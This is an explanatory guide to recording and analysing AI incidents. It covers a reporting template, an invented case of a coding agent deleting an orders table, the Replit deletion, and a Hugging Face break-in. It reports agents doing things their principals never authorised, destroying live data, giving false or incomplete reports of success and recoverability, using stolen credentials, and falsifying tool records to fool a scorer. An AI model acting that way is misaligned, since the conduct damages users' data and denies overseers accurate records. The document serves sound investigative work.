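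The reporter then describes what the system did or failed to do in a free-text field with the instruction "Describe observable system behaviour. Avoid causal explanations." Next, the reporter identifies each system that may have contributed, giving the model's name, version and type, its intended and actual use, how autonomously it worked, its connections to external tools, any known limitations or safeguards, and its interactions with other systems. A section on impact covers who or what the incident affected, how it affected them and the type of harm. Here the reporter again marks figures as known, estimated or unknown, this time for the number of users affected, the number of other people affected and the economic damage.

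A separate block at the end covers causality. The reporter describes the suspected contributing factors in free text and ticks all that apply from a list of eight, which includes data issues, user behaviour and gaps in governance. A ninth box is "Unknown". Both fields carry an asterisk, which usually marks a compulsory field, so the reporter must answer but can leave the cause open.

Asking about suspected causes in a separate block gives reporters who have a theory somewhere to put it other than the description. They can also tick several factors, so they don't have to settle on a single root cause. But a compulsory question with eight possible causes and one "Unknown" encourages people to guess on the first day, when they know least, and that guess can anchor the judgement of everyone who reads the report. Sidhu and colleagues evidently accept this risk, because they count suspected causes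 among the things a reporter can reasonably provide at the start. Whether they are right depends on how readily reporters tick "Unknown". The paper has no data on this, since it proposes the template as a starting point and does not test it.

The template also applies its own principle of transparency sparingly. Only the three dates and the three measures of impact have boxes for known, estimated and unknown. The model version has an asterisk but no such boxes, although a business that rents a model through someone else's product may not know which version it used. The template also has no dedicated fields for the exact inputs and outputs, how someone noticed the problem, what people looked for and did not find, or the source of each entry. An organisation could add these to its own record and still use the template for the reports it sends out.

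Even so, the instruction to avoid causal explanations is better than some official wording. Sidhu and colleagues quote a question from the European Commission's template, "What went wrong with the system?" Anyone who answers it accepts that the system was at fault.

### Four sentences about a deleted table

In this invented example, a small online shop keeps its real and test data in one database. At 10:14 on 8 September 2026, a developer tells a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands) to "clean up the test data". At 10:17 the agent deletes the tables test_customers, test_payments and orders. The orders table held the shop's customer orders. A minute later the agent writes, "Done. The test data has been cleaned up."

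The agent had permission to read DATA_RULES.md, a file in the project folder that contains the line "Never change the orders table". At 11:05 a support worker finds that customers' order pages are empty. At 11:32 the developer asks the agent why it deleted the table. It replies, "I assumed orders was left over from testing."

By noon, four colleagues have each posted an explanation in the team's chat. The table below lists each explanation next to the observations that could replace it.

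| What a colleague wrote | What the record should contain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent went rogue and wiped our customer data." | At 10:17:42 the account agent_dev deleted the tables test_customers, test_payments and orders. The latest backup of orders has 18,412 rows. | Database log; backup made at 02:00 |
| "It ignored the rule about the orders table." | DATA_RULES.md contained the line "Never change the orders table". The agent's account could read the file. The transcript contains no command that opens it. | Project folder; account settings; search of the transcript for the file's name |
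| "Then it lied and said everything was fine." | At 10:18:05 the agent wrote, "Done. The test data has been cleaned up." The message did not mention the orders table. | Transcript |
| "The developer gave it a sloppy prompt." | The whole instruction was "clean up the test data". It named no table. | Transcript |

"Went rogue" means the agent acted against its instructions, which an investigation would have to establish. "Lied" assumes an intention to deceive, as it did with the Philadelphia tip, but the agent may have believed the orders were test data. The observation includes what the message left out, because a later investigator might well need it.

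"Ignored" is the hardest of the four to replace, because an agent can only ignore a rule it has seen. The transcript contains no command that opens the file, but the agent may still have seen the rule, because some coding tools automatically add certain project files to the model's input at the start of a session. "The agent never read the rule" would therefore be as much an inference as "ignored", though it sounds more forgiving.

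The fourth sentence blames a person. The rewrite keeps the instruction's original wording and the useful part of the criticism, that the instruction did not name a table. If someone had summarised the instruction as "delete the test data", readers could not ask whether "clean up" had to mean deletion.

The labelling instructions in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) require each failure's name to describe observable behaviour. They tell labellers to avoid "confusion" and "reasoning failure" because these terms are too vague. They also treat two incidents as the same failure only if one specific safeguard would detect or prevent both. It's hard to think of a specific safeguard for an agent that "got confused", but "deleted a table that the instruction did not name" immediately suggests one.

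ICAO generally prefers the active voice because it is less ambiguous, but accepts the passive when nobody knows who did something. When the support worker first raised the alarm, the most anyone could properly write was "the order pages are empty". Naming the agent at 11:05 would have been a guess, though it later proved right.

### Filling in the fields

The rest of the observation part could look like this on the afternoon of the incident.

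| Field | Entry | Source | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact input | "clean up the test data" | Transcript | Known |
| Exact output | Three delete commands and the closing message, attached in full | Transcript | Known |
| Model and version | Version 3.2 of the coding tool; model behind it not stated | Tool's start-up message | Tool known; model unknown |
| Settings | Commands ran without asking for approval; randomness setting not shown | Settings file | Approval known; randomness unknown |
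| Tools and permissions | Command line and database; could read every project file and delete any table | Account settings | Known |
| Times | Instruction 10:14, deletion 10:17, closing message 10:18, problem noticed 11:05, table restored 12:40 | Transcript, database log, support worker's note | Known to the minute |
| Who noticed | A support worker, who saw empty order pages after a customer phoned | Her note | Known |
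| What was affected | 18,412 orders unavailable until 12:40; about 60 newer ones still missing | Backup; payment company's records | First figure known; second estimated |
| Looked for and not found | A command opening DATA_RULES.md; a deletion by any other account from 10:00 to 10:30; a request for confirmation | Searches of the transcript and database log | Known |
| Never logged | The full text sent to the model; customers' failed attempts to order while the table was missing | Tool's documentation; shop's web team | Unknown |

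The model's version and settings are the easiest fields to neglect, because they seem unrelated to what went wrong. But in the three faults behind the Claude complaints of August 2025, what users saw depended on which model they used and where they bought access. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations log version identifiers and settings while a system is running, and keep a dated history of updates and further training. If the shop's supplier had switched models the day before, that history would be the only way to find out.

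The record should list the agent's permissions separately from its actions. The agent had permission to delete any table in the database, and it deleted three. A record of only the deletions would leave out how the shop had set up the account before the developer typed anything.

People can mean different things by the same time label. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's form leaves "end date" undefined, so it could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They define it as the moment when the systems believed to have contributed were working normally again. That definition fits the shop poorly, because the table came back at 12:40, some orders are still missing, and the agent may have been working normally the whole time. It is safer to give each event its own time and say what happened then. The record should also say which clock each time comes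 from. ICAO has investigators state whether they are using local or universal time, and two computers at the same shop can easily disagree by more than the 23 seconds between the deletion and the agent's closing message.

The entry about who noticed the problem should contain what that person saw, in her own words if possible. "Order pages empty" is an observation she could make. If a colleague changes this to "database deleted", it will look as if she knew more than she did and the deletion was discovered sooner than it was.

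Negative findings also need an entry. ICAO has standard wording for the absence of a fire: "There was no evidence of fire in flight or after the impact." If the aircraft had no technical defects, the report should say that too. Otherwise readers can't tell whether investigators checked and found nothing or never checked. An AI record should also say where people looked. "No other account deleted anything between 10:00 and 10:30, according to the database log" is a narrower claim than "No other account deleted anything," and a colleague could repeat the check or extend it to 09:00.

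The last field is for evidence that never existed. If investigators cannot recover an aircraft's flight recorder, ICAO wants them to explain why. If the aircraft carried no recorder, the report should note that and whether the rules required one. At the shop, the equivalent gap is the full text that the tool sent to the model, which would show whether the model received the rule from DATA_RULES.md. Without this entry, someone reading the record six months later might assume the text was archived somewhere, or take the missing command as proof that the agent never saw the rule.

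Such gaps are sometimes outside the organisation's control. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a deployer may be unable to monitor everything its users put into a model. They also acknowledge that collecting less personal data, which protects users, can leave too little information to trace what happened.

### Descriptions always assume something

Philosophers of science often describe observation as "theory-laden", because what people notice and how they describe it depend on what they already believe. On this view, separating observations from hypotheses is impossible in principle. The shop's record supports this view. The database log contains the name of an account, so "the agent deleted the table" assumes that nobody else was using that account. "Deleted" is also a causal word, since it means that a command made the table disappear. If the instruction to avoid causal explanations ruled out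 every causal word, nobody could follow it.

Filling in the forms also requires some theory of the cause. Sidhu and colleagues ask for details of every system whose behaviour "may have contributed", so reporters need some idea of the cause before they know which systems to list. ICAO lets the amount of weather information in a report depend on how much the weather mattered to the accident, which is a question for the analysis.

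But the descriptions in a record only have to be free of the theories in dispute, not of all theory. One test is whether people who disagree about the cause would all accept the sentence. The developer who blames the agent and the supplier who blames the instruction can both accept "it named no table". They wouldn't both accept "the agent failed to check the rules", because "failed" implies that checking was the agent's job. The template's instruction makes sense on this reading, since "deleted" is fine because nobody disputes it, and "deleted by mistake" is not.

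The test covers only the explanations people have thought of. If it later emerged that a colleague had been using the agent's account that morning, "The agent deleted the table" would have assumed one of two possible explanations. The entry in the record would still be accurate, because it names only the account. Staying close to the log's wording and attaching the log are easy precautions against this problem.

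Choosing what to include is harder, because omissions can bias a record even if every sentence in it is neutral. ICAO tells the specialist groups in a large investigation to report all relevant facts, whether or not they think them significant, and wants the final report to include conflicting evidence. Annex 13 also requires governments to set up an investigation authority independent of anyone who could interfere with it. An AI developer that writes its own record has no such independence, and could follow all the advice on wording while leaving out awkward facts.

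### The burden on reporters

People may not fill in a long form. The template has about 30 fields, more than half marked with an asterisk, and those about the system repeat for each system involved. The shop's record would add several more. Sidhu and colleagues accept that making more incidents reportable may increase the burden on reporters and the authorities that receive the reports. They also note that little work has been done on helping members of the public who lack technical knowledge to report voluntarily. The customer who phoned the shop, for example, could not have named the model or its architecture.

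Neither they nor ICAO give figures for how many reports a longer form would lose, so the size of this effect is uncertain. A longer form also has benefits. ICAO suggests that a well-designed form can double as a checklist for the investigator, and few people would think to record the absence of a fire without a heading to remind them. *Survivability Evacuation Aspects in Final Reports*, from the pilots' federation IFALPA, says that too much detail can overwhelm readers, but too little cannot support safety recommendations or trend analysis.

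Aviation handles this partly by asking for less at first. Under Annex 13, a country notifying others of an accident has 13 items to cover, but it sends whatever is readily available without waiting for the rest. For small investigations, many countries use shortened reports, which ICAO says save time and resources. Sidhu and colleagues take the same approach with their pragmatic first report, suggesting that details that are hard to assess early, such as the number of users harmed, might be better left optional or for a follow-up. By that reasoning, the causality fields should also be optional in a first report, since the cause is usually harder to assess than the number of people affected.

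The person who noticed the problem also doesn't need to do most of the work. At the shop, software could have recorded the input, output, settings, permissions and most of the timestamps automatically, so the support worker would only have had to write two sentences about what she saw. An engineer could then add the searches and the gaps. This only works if the organisation set up its logging before the incident, and it means storing more data about customers who only placed an order. The shop's record can give the number of rows in the orders table without copying any of them, but a full transcript might well contain customers' names and addresses, which someone would have to remove before sharing it.

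## How much logs, reruns and a model's own account can show

The shop's record now holds a database log, a transcript, the agent's explanation and the results of several searches. Someone needs to judge how strong each is as evidence before using it to argue for a cause, and that depends on the claim. The database log is strong evidence that the account agent_dev deleted the orders table at 10:17, but it contains no evidence of why. The agent's explanation gives a reason, but the log can't confirm it.

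The grade depends partly on the evidence's provenance, meaning where it came from, who handled it and whether anyone, including the AI agent itself, could have altered it.

### When a failure does not happen again

Suppose the developer restores a copy of the database, types "clean up the test data" 20 times, and the agent never touches the orders table. The log still shows that the original deletion happened, so "could not reproduce" is not a reason to close the case. The reruns are evidence only about how often such a deletion happens.

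If a failure has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 1 per cent of runs, there is only an 18 per cent chance that it will recur at least once in 20 reruns. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 299 reruns, because 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

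| Failure rate per run | Chance of a recurrence in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 5 |
| 10 per cent | 88 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 18 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs. The limit is the rate p at which n clean runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of happening, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p this is roughly 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 clean runs put the rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and the developer's 20 put it below about 15 per cent. The shop's entry should read "no deletion of orders in 20 runs; a rate above about 15 per cent is unlikely under these conditions". The rates that 20 reruns usually miss still matter, because a business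 that used the agent ten times a day would meet a 1 per cent failure every ten days on average.

The phrase "under these conditions" matters because the formula assumes that p stays the same. The supplier could have replaced the model behind the shop's coding tool since the incident. The context may differ if the original session included earlier messages or the tool had loaded different files. The environment may differ too, since a restored copy of a database is not the live one. Any of these changes can turn a failure that occurs 5 per cent of the time into one that never occurs, or the reverse, and the 3/n bound then doesn't apply to the system involved in the incident.

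Sometimes a faithful rerun is impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Even with the model, rerunning agents alone would have shown little, because they would have had no messages to respond to. In the actual incident, about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and over 90 per cent of those already active there quickly joined the attack. Agents rerun together would not have been independent of one another, because one agent's discovery changed what the others did.

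Reruns can also fail to be independent because the outputs vary too little. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran a model twice without changing anything and got identical text in every case. With a set-up like that, 299 reruns give no more information than one. But the repeatability also meant that when they altered something inside the model and its answer changed, they could attribute the change to the alteration. Where outputs do vary, such a comparison needs many runs both with and without the alteration. If the shop's agent deleted the table three times in 100 runs without the rules file and once in 100 with it, the difference could easily be chance.

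An investigator can save effort by replaying the stored transcript up to a chosen point and letting the model continue from there. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built their tests this way in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, with a tool call and its result already filled in. They point out that this shows how a model continues after a tool result, but not whether it would have chosen to call the tool. They also looked for reasoning in which a model recognised that it was being tested. Such reasoning was rare for most of their 15 models but reached 14.1 per cent for Kimi K2.6 in one condition. Twenty identical requests on a copied database may well look like a test to the model being investigated.

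### What the Replit agent wrote about itself

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation, had panicked when queries came back empty, and had violated an instruction to wait for human approval. Tom's Hardware quotes it as admitting "a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent also wrote that he could not get the data back. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, it said that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database.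 Lemkin then found that "the rollback did work". The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own documentation, under which a rollback also covers database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The accounts differ on how he recovered it, but both contradict the agent's claim that he could not.

Each of the agent's statements needs its own assessment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. The command log and the chat could show whether it had permission. Its claim that the data could not be recovered was false, as trying the rollback showed. Nobody can confirm that it acted out of panic, because logs don't record motives. The agent's contrite tone did not indicate which of its statements were true.

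When someone asks a language model why it deleted a database, it generates a plausible continuation of the conversation so far, including the question. It normally has no stored record of what drove its earlier commands beyond the transcript, which a human can read too. People who break something important and then apologise often write that they panicked, so "I panicked" is a plausible reply whatever happened inside the model. The explanation could still be right. A model may even have some access to its earlier processing, but the reply alone cannot show that it does.

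The explanation therefore belongs in the record as an output. For the shop, the entry would be "At 11:32, when the developer asked why it deleted the table, the agent wrote, 'I assumed orders was left over from testing.'" The confidence label "known" applies only to the agent having written this sentence, and whether it assumed anything remains "unknown". The record also needs the exact question, since "Why did you ignore the freeze?" contains an accusation that the model may accept. A simple check is to put the question to several fresh copies of the conversation, in neutral and accusing versions. Conflicting answers would show how much the explanation depends on the wording or on chance, but matching answers wouldn't prove the explanation true, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

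An unreliable explanation can still be a useful lead. Anyone with Replit's logs could check whether queries had come back empty just before the deletion, though not whether the agent panicked. If they had come back empty, it would be worth testing whether the agent deletes data when a database appears empty.

The false statement about recovery also has more than one possible explanation. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent "apparently tried to cover up" what it had done. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known what recovery options existed. The documentation shows that Replit's customers had access to correct information, but it does not show that the agent did. Masad's remedies did not require answering these questions. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a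 planning-only mode for the agent.

Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and that if he had, he would have found that "it was wrong". He presumably meant that the deletion wasn't permanent, since Masad had confirmed the deletion itself.

### Reasoning written before the action

A model's chain of thought deserves more attention than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the chain of thought comes before the action and can influence it. But the record should state which version of the reasoning its author saw. Li and colleagues distinguish the computation inside the model, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to users. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. For example, a summary might leave out the model's doubts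 and changes of mind, making its reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation like the Replit agent's is the version furthest from the computation. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues only thirty snippets of raw reasoning, so their report puts paraphrased snippets in curly brackets to distinguish them.

Reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects what drives the answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a question with and without a hint, selecting the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.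 Young also cites a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, which found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

These percentages depend partly on how the cases are scored. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they recognise. Keyword counts seem too crude to support that conclusion, but the gap is a good reason to keep the reasoning as well as the answer.

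The study by Gema and colleagues is closer to agent incidents because it varies where the influence comes from. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some versions stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers measured how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A second AI judge confirmed the pattern but gave higher rates for every model, so the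 ranking of the conditions is more reliable than the exact rates.

This is a problem for incident investigators because agents get much of their information through tools. Telling models in advance to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four, and four of the seven also became worse at recording influences from the user's message.

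*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to tests of this kind, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Any explanation leaves things out, and an omission doesn't make the rest false. The paper also warns of the opposite mistake, since a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence. It tested only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but both points concern the method and would apply to larger ones. Li and colleagues planted false claims that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. In their selected set, 73 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert, but seven different tests inside the model failed to find a specific place where the claim took effect. They concluded that a mention does not establish how the claim acted on the model.

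None of these studies measured a closed frontier model from 2026, the kind behind the year's best-known incidents, and their questions were much simpler than a long agent task. Their exact rates therefore shouldn't go into an incident record, but the results do support giving less weight to a model's silence about an influence than to a mention of it. If a model acknowledges a real influence 40 per cent of the time, its reasoning will omit it the other 60 per cent, so silence is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. An explicit statement is stronger evidence, at least about what information the model had. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is strong evidence that the agent had information about the limit, but it doesn't show why the agent went beyond it.

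### Tool records that agents had falsified

Even the tool calls and results in a transcript, which look like the hardest evidence available, can misrepresent what happened. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some tool records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or just over 7 per cent.

This does not mean that 7 per cent of the records were false. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the falsifications the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot. In one, the recorded output did not match what the recorded command would have printed. The investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their automated search missed several cases. They also acknowledge that a sufficiently thorough falsification might leave no trace. They think it unlikely that one occurred, because they would expect to have seen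 some attempts of intermediate seriousness as well, and they found none.

The agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents did not give deceiving humans as a reason, but a false record still misleads human readers.

A log deserves a higher grade if a separate system wrote it and the agent could not reach it. Agents in the Hugging Face incident edited some log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. The shop's database log may not be independent of the agent, because the agent's account could delete any table. If the database keeps its log in a table, the agent could have deleted that too. Someone should check where the log is kept before using it to settle a disagreement.

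It also matters when evidence was copied, because agents may already have been able to alter it. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but it says agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages, but they cannot rule it out.

The investigators found no evidence that agents had tried to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer. Some agents described the falsification in their reasoning, next to the false output. A chain of thought can expose a false tool record even if it is a poor guide to the agent's motive, so always trusting logs over reasoning would not work.

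### AI readers that believed what they read

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, too short a time for anyone to read all those transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. It made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, it would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In interviews published by The Indian Express, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", and Greenblatt described the models as "a little bit sloppy".

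In one case an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described the change as if it were harmless. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the behaviour, it replied that the first might have overstated how concerning it was, partly because the agent had obtained approval from the message board, although that approval came from the other agents taking part.

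Li and colleagues found something similar under controlled conditions. They gave three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's analysis of whether the code was vulnerable, and the correct answer, then had them vote on whether the analysis was correct. The models marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. They accepted one that blamed a memory error on a mechanism that cannot occur. When the researchers required quotations from the code as evidence, the models marked almost no analysis as correct. Telling an AI reader to be more suspicious may therefore just shift it from wrongly accepting analyses to wrongly rejecting them. The models tested were older than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Li and colleagues expect newer ones to do better.

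Giving an AI reader the chain of thought may not help much either. Gema and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether an answer followed a user's preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the reasoning raised its score by at most 0.019, with no detectable gain when the preference came through a tool.

Wijk and colleagues spot-checked their AI readers' findings by hand and adjusted the readers' instructions when they noticed problems. To check whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the action that created each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly more than the sample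 alone can establish, since with one message in 100 untraced, the true share of untraced messages could be nearly 5 per cent.

The investigators also had to estimate when individual actions took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. To test their method, they hid known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates fell within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a weaker check on stretches with few of them. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes.

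These are good checks on completeness and timing, but they don't measure how often the AI summaries were wrong about an agent's behaviour. The investigators had only their spot checks for that. Wijk and colleagues say that they deferred to the AI readers "to a substantial extent", and that they noticed no deliberate deception by the AI readers but could not rule it out. They also say that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute.

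A search that finds nothing needs its own check, because the reader may have missed what it was looking for. For example, Claude's review of Anthropic's transcripts found the four known incidents and no others. That is encouraging, but a reader that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. An organisation could get a better estimate of how many incidents the reader misses by planting a few dozen known cases among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. The record should then give that count next to the search result, along with the model used, its instructions and which passages a person has read.

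## Listing rival explanations and weighing them

The shop's record now has graded observations but no cause, and the four colleagues in the team's chat still have their theories. Those theories belong in the hypothesis part of the record, a table with one row for each candidate cause. Each row lists the evidence for and against that cause and the next test that would separate it from its rivals. A last row, "something not listed", stays in the table until the case is closed.

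| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction: the agent took orders to be part of the test data | The instruction named no table | None yet | Run the task many times with the original instruction and many times with one that names the two test tables |
| Faulty tool output: the coding tool gave the model a wrong description of the database | None yet | None yet | Start the same version of the tool on a copy of the project, with full logging, and read what it sends to the model about orders |
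| Known prohibition ignored: the rule reached the model, which deleted the table anyway | The rule existed, and the agent's account could read the file | The transcript contains no command that opens DATA_RULES.md | In the same logged start, see whether the tool loads DATA_RULES.md by itself |
| Something not listed | – | – | Find out who else could use the agent's account that morning; ask an outsider to read the transcript |

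A test helps here only if the rival explanations predict different results. Repeating "clean up the test data" on a copy would show the shop how often the agent deletes the orders table, but all three named hypotheses predict that it sometimes will. The logged start is much more useful for the effort, since it takes a few minutes and provides evidence about two hypotheses at once. It depends on the supplier not having changed the tool in the meantime.

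The shop never logged the full text that the tool sent to the model, so nobody could have seen evidence for or against faulty tool output. The "None yet" in the row for that explanation is therefore no reason to delete the row.

The last row would have been part of the right answer about Claude in August 2025. Someone listing explanations for the complaints on 27 August could have thought of a bad deployment or ordinary variation in feedback, but hardly anyone would have listed a dormant compiler bug.

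### Finding candidates

A list of explanations drawn from a team's chat will lean towards the agent and the developer, because everyone can see what those two did. The framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* helps people consider other explanations. It divides its three categories into 11 types of factor and matches the categories with the records that could test them.

| Category | Types | A candidate at the shop | Where to look |
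|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data; learning methods; system prompt; scaffolding | The tool left the rules file out of the model's input | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | Task definition; tools; information | "Clean up" was vague; the account could delete any table | User's prompt, files and pages the agent received, each tool's version, permissions, errors and state |
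| Cognitive errors | Observation; understanding; decision-making; carrying out actions | The agent took orders for test data | The model's reasoning, replies and actions |

The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives a model in every session. Scaffolding is the code around the model that assembles its input and runs its tools. Someone who reads only the conversation sees neither, which is one reason people tend to leave them out of their first guesses.

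The paper stresses that the term "cognitive errors" does not assume a human-like mind. The four types still help separate the possible meanings of a phrase like "the agent got it wrong". At the shop, the agent may have overlooked the rules file (observation), mistaken the orders for test data (understanding), chosen to delete without asking (decision-making), or planned to delete two tables and included a third by mistake (carrying out actions). Requiring confirmation before each deletion would help with all four, but making the rules file more prominent would help with only one or two.

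The model's reasoning and replies can bear on all three categories. For cognitive errors, they are almost the only evidence apart from reruns. The reasoning may leave out what influenced the model, but it is still a good source of hypotheses. *Model Incrimination* (2026) investigates whether worrying behaviour comes from bad intent or something more innocent, such as confusion. It uses the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then tests them by changing the model's environment. Nobody can check a conclusion about a model's motives against a known answer, so the paper's standard of evidence is whether independent experiments support the same conclusion.

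Some rival explanations fit the same visible behavior. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists two possible cognitive errors. Copilot may not have distinguished the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Readers can't determine which from the public advisories, though they might from the reasoning and activity logs. The shop has much the same problem in deciding between a misread instruction and an ignored rule.

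System factors can be hard to identify, even for the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. Listing each change only in its own row would have left out that explanation, so it is sometimes worth giving a combination its own row.

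Evidence may also be deleted after a set time. When Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some customers to store nothing. If a test needs the supplier's logs, the record should give the deadline for requesting them.

### Heuer's matrix

The best-known method for comparing explanations comes from intelligence work. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial questions, where analysts may later have to show what they considered. It has eight steps:

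1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the matter differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and mark how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix, removing items that fit every hypothesis equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses by how much evidence is inconsistent with them, and provisionally prefer the one with the least.
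6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Step 5 is unusual in its emphasis on inconsistent evidence. However much evidence supports a favourite theory, it may support the rivals just as well. For example, every explanation in the shop case fits the fact that the agent deleted two tables of test data before it reported success.

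In the shop case, step 4 of the method removes most of the evidence. The main evidence left is the lack of a command opening DATA_RULES.md, which is inconsistent with the explanation that the AI knew of the prohibition. Misread instruction and faulty tool output are tied, with no evidence against either. Step 6 then shows that the ranking depends on one search of one transcript, and step 8 leads to the logged start. The result is sensible but modest for eight steps.

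### The trial with intelligence analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation who had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of the analysts to take a half-day course in the method and told that half to use it. The other half could work however they liked.

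Both groups had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. They also had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the man's language, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. From this they could calculate that he most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

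Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36 per cent) chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who reached a conclusion (33 per cent). Guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

The course did make analysts more thorough. Twenty-three of those who took it identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the others, and 15 checked how their conclusion would change under different assumptions, compared with one. But only three trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 untrained analysts. Heuer's method has no step for such base rates, which are how common each possibility is before one looks at the evidence. Nine trained analysts also gave a final answer that did not match their own matrix. The researchers could check the working of 16 untrained analysts and found no such mismatch.

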